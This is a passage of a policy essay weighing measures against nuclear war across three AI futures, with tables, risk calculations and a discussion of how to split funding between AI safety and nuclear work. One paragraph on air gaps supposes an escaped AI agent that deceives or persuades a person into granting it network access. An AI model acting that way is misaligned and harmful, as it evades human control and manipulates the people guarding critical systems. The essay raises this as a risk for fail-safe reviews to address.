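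The same kind of test can be applied using three possible futures for AI. In the first, one state gains decisive AI within about five years and can disarm or dominate its rivals. In the second, several states hold strong but non-decisive AI for decades. In the third, AI advances slowly, or armed forces are slow to adopt it, and nuclear forces work much as they do now. A measure fails in a future if it stops reducing the risk there or starts to increase it.

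| Measure | How it lowers the risk | Evidence | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | Leaders can correct a false belief before anyone fires | Both groups on the 2024 panel expected it to help most, but some states ignore the lines they have | Little money, but both ends need regular use and upkeep | Decisive AI, once the leader no longer needs to bargain |
| Fail-safe review | A government finds and repairs routes to accidental or unauthorised use | Second on the panel; after its false alarms NORAD found and fixed several faults | Staff time, repairs, and a secret list of flaws that spies would want | Several strong AIs, if a government does it once while its software keeps changing |
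| More decision time | Leaders can wait for better evidence | Officers exposed the 1979 and 1980 errors by checking other sensors | A state that waits may lose its silo missiles | Decisive AI, if the other weapons would not survive either |
| Human-control rule | A person can stop a machine's mistake | Petrov doubted a false warning, but nobody has tested a rule in a crisis | Small for a secure state, high for one that expects to lose its leaders | Several strong AIs, if software shapes what the person believes |
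| Launch notification | Crews do not mistake a test for an attack | Norway gave notice in 1995, but it did not reach Russian radar crews | Very small | Decisive AI, because it does nothing about a planned attack |
| Limits on attacking NC3 | Governments worry less about losing their command | Most wargame teams given a cyberweapon against a rival's arsenal used it | Less intelligence, and one option fewer in a war | Decisive AI, because the leader gains most by cheating |
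| Resilient forces | More weapons and launch orders survive an attack | In models, cheap countermeasures defeat costly satellite networks | From netting to submarines that take a decade to build | Decisive AI, if it finds the weapons anyway |
| Numerical cap | Each side can plan for a known threat | Russia apparently stayed close to New START's limits after inspections stopped | Years of talks, and inspections that reveal secrets | Several strong AIs, with three rivals and faster weapons production |

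Slow AI progress would not cause any of the eight measures to fail, though old obstacles such as the war in Ukraine and the dispute over Taiwan would remain. Most of the measures fail if decisive AI arrives, but only at the end of the transition. During the five years before that, leaders can still misread a warning or lose contact with their forces, and they may be more frightened than they are today.

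Measures that take effect quickly are therefore more valuable. A fail-safe review that takes a year would leave four of the five years to benefit from its findings, while a treaty that takes six years to negotiate and ratify would come too late. This favours measures that a government can begin alone, such as reviews, more decision time and some kinds of resilience. Hotlines require a partner but can be set up without inspectors.

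### Reviews that keep up with the software

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to conduct regular, independent and comprehensive fail-safe reviews that now also examine AI. It argues that earlier reviews relied on three assumptions that AI may undermine: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that people remain central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. A review limited to launch systems would miss AI used for intelligence or targeting.

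Reviewers should check air gaps, which physically separate networks from the internet. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, a Harvard lecture, Bunn (2026) asks whether an air gap would be enough to keep out AI agents that had escaped human control. The Stuxnet malware reached an Iranian enrichment plant that had an air gap. An agent might also persuade or deceive a person into giving it access, which network engineering could not prevent.

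Secrecy limits how much reviews can reassure rivals. A government can repair its own systems without telling anyone, but then its rivals get no reassurance. If it publishes its findings, it may reveal weaknesses to an attacker. States could exchange a description of the method and the date of the last review without sharing the results. This would reveal very little to an attacker, but it would also give rivals very little evidence that the systems are sound.

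### Waiting, and the race back to alert

The usual objection to lower alert levels is that they may not last through a crisis. Suppose two rivals each need a day to make their missiles ready. Whichever starts first will be able to fire a few hours before the other, so a frightened government has a reason to start early. The Carnegie finding suggests that a government could do so while a crisis was still small.

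A government can avoid much of this problem by changing its plans instead of its equipment. If it plans to absorb an attack and then retaliate from submarines or hidden launchers, its missiles can stay ready to fire without having to be fired within ten minutes. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) recommends such a change, along with an agreement that nuclear weapons exist solely to deter nuclear attack. Rivals cannot confirm a change of plan by satellite and may not believe it, but the benefit comes mainly from the government's own greater patience, which does not depend on whether rivals believe it.

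More decision time works only for states whose forces can survive an attack, so it belongs together with resilient forces. A state with twenty silos and no submarines would take a large risk by promising to wait.

### When resilience looks like a build-up

A survivable weapon can also be a good first-strike weapon, and a rival has to plan for both uses. For example, supporters of the American submarine-launched nuclear cruise missile value the submarine's ability to hide and want the option of a limited nuclear response to limited nuclear use. Critics fear that putting the missile on attack submarines would blur the line between conventional and nuclear operations and make escalation more likely. Nelson and Kvaratskhelia found that the two sides disagree less about the missile's technical characteristics than about how future crises will unfold, so more engineering data would not settle their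 main disagreement.

Some ways of protecting a force are much less alarming than others. Suppose a state has 100 missiles, expects 20 to survive an attack, and wants 40 to survive. It could double its arsenal to 200, or use decoys, netting and better movement to double the share that survives.

| | Missiles before an attack | Share surviving | Missiles surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 20% | 20 |
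| Twice as many missiles | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Better hiding | 100 | 40% | 40 |

Both choices give the same retaliation, but the first leaves a rival facing twice as many missiles in a surprise attack. Better hiding has a drawback too, since launchers that are hard to find are also hard to count, which makes a numerical cap harder to verify. Backup command links have fewer drawbacks, because they increase the number of weapons that receive an order without adding any weapons.

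A rival may still object if it had been counting on limiting the damage from a war by destroying most of those missiles, because even netting reduces its ability to do that. The United States has long been interested in damage limitation, so it would not welcome Chinese decoys, even though they threaten nobody.

Numerical caps can also conflict with resilience because a low ceiling gives an attacker fewer targets to hit. This would matter more if AI could find launchers more reliably. A cap that limits warheads but lets each side spread them over many launchers would reduce the danger. It would also reverse SALT I's incentive to load more warheads onto each missile.

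### How much a faster AI future takes away

A worked example shows how much the value of nuclear-risk work depends on expectations about AI. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 0.3 percent every year, a little above the rate implied by the 2024 experts and a little below the Metaculus estimate for 2022. The chance of at least one war in $n$ years is

$$1 - (1 - 0.003)^n$$

Suppose also that nuclear risk lasts five years if one state gains decisive AI, 30 years if several states hold strong AI, and 50 years if AI advances slowly. The last two columns show the weights two people might put on these futures.

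| Future | Years of nuclear risk | Cumulative risk | Moderate view | Fast view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state gains decisive AI soon | 5 | 1.5% | 30% | 80% |
| Several states hold strong AI | 30 | 8.6% | 50% | 15% |
| AI advances slowly | 50 | 14% | 20% | 5% |
| Weighted average | | | 7.5% | 3.2% |

A measure that cuts the yearly risk by a small fixed percentage cuts the cumulative risk by about the same percentage, so it is worth less when the cumulative risk is lower. On the moderate view, it is worth about half as much as it would be if AI progress were certain to be slow, and on the fast view, slightly less than a quarter as much.

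Those discounts are too steep for most real measures, because few last 50 years. New START, for example, was in force for 15 years. Over 15 years, the cumulative risk is 4.4 percent in either of the slower futures. A 15-year measure keeps about 80 percent of its slow-future value on the moderate view and 47 percent on the fast one. Someone who expects AI to bring drastic change soon should therefore be more sceptical about founding a permanent institution than about repairing a warning system.

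Uncertainty about nuclear risk matters more here than uncertainty about AI. For example, the experts' median estimates imply that spending $500 million would add 10 percentage points to the chance that a crisis communications network is adopted, and that the network would cut the risk of nuclear war by 25 percent. With the moderate view's cumulative risk of 7.5 percent, the spending would lower the chance of nuclear war by about 0.19 percentage points. The superforecasters' medians and their yearly risk of about 0.05 percent give a reduction of about 0.016 points, a twelfth as much. Moving from the moderate to the fast view of AI cuts the value by a factor of only 2.4.

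These calculations test how sensitive the answer is and do not estimate the cost of saving a life. Williams and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness. Their question treats a war that kills 10 million people the same as one that kills a billion, although preventing the larger war could account for most of a policy's value.

### Money for AI or for nuclear risk

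People who would put AI risk ahead of nuclear risk can cite forecasts of human extinction. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that a commission of the medical journal The Lancet relied on a 2022 forecasting tournament. Superforecasters in the tournament put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 0.4 percent, and AI specialists put it at 3 percent. The median forecasts for extinction through nuclear war were 0.074 percent among superforecasters and 0.55 percent among specialists. Both groups therefore considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to end humanity.

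Some people in the AI industry think the near-term danger from AI is far greater. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. At 0.3 percent a year, the chance of a nuclear war over the same decade is about 3 percent, and most such wars would leave survivors. Anyone who shares Hubinger's estimate, or Aschenbrenner's expectation that a lead of months could be decisive, has a strong reason to spend the next dollar on AI.

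That conclusion depends on treating extinction as more important than any other harm. The tournament's superforecasters also gave a 4 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and its specialists gave 8 percent. A donor who cares mainly about people alive today has much more reason to fund nuclear work than the extinction figures suggest. The estimates for AI are also no firmer than those for nuclear war, since one puts the risk at 0.4 percent in a century and another at 10 percent in a decade.

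The nuclear side's main reply is that the worked example understates the danger of the transition. It holds the yearly risk at 0.3 percent while one state gains the power to disarm the others, which is when its rivals would have most reason to threaten war. If those five years were five times as dangerous, at 1.5 percent a year, the chance of war during them would be 7.3 percent. The fast view's weighted average would then be 7.8 percent, above the moderate view's original 7.5 percent. Someone who expects decisive AI soon could therefore have as much reason to worry about nuclear war as anyone else.

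Nobody knows whether AI will raise the yearly risk. Slovic and Lin think that existing systems could do so without any superintelligence, partly by speeding up spirals of escalation. Bunn separates the path to nuclear use into stages and thinks AI could help or harm at each. In simplified form, the yearly risk is

$$\text{crises per year} \times \text{chance of conflict} \times \text{chance of nuclear use}$$

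where each chance assumes that the stage before it has happened. If AI raised all three terms by 20 percent, the risk would rise by 73 percent. But Bunn notes that AI might also help negotiators find new ideas and avoid crises. If it cut the number of crises by 30 percent and raised the other two terms by 20 percent, the total would hardly change.

A higher risk is also not necessarily easier to reduce. A hotline or a fail-safe review could prevent a war that began with a false alarm, but would do little to stop a government that understood its position correctly and chose to attack before it lost its deterrent. The measures that directly address the fear of losing a deterrent are resilient forces and a believable promise from the leading state, which philanthropists cannot buy.

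Some funders support both AI safety and nuclear work. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, paid for the 2024 forecasting study. Longview Philanthropy, which also supports AI safety, paid for the New America study of the cruise missile. These grants suggest that funders who take AI seriously still see some value in nuclear work, though they don't show how either would divide additional money between the two fields.

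Some campaigners reject the choice. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) describes a July meeting in Rome where Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders urged governments to halt both arms races. Daryl Kimball, who spoke there, likewise argues in his Arms Control Today article that governments cannot manage the two dangers in isolation. This is convincing for AI in warning and command systems, where the same safeguard addresses both dangers. It is less convincing for a warhead cap or for research on how language models learn, which have little to do with each other and still compete for money.

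Perry World House thinks agreements may be easier to reach where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than in most other parts of either subject, and has begun a project to find proposals that China and the United States might both accept. Work on this overlap lacks both people and money. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, frontier AI developers generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. Training people in both fields would cost far less than $500 million, and governments would need those people for a fail-safe review in any of the three futures.
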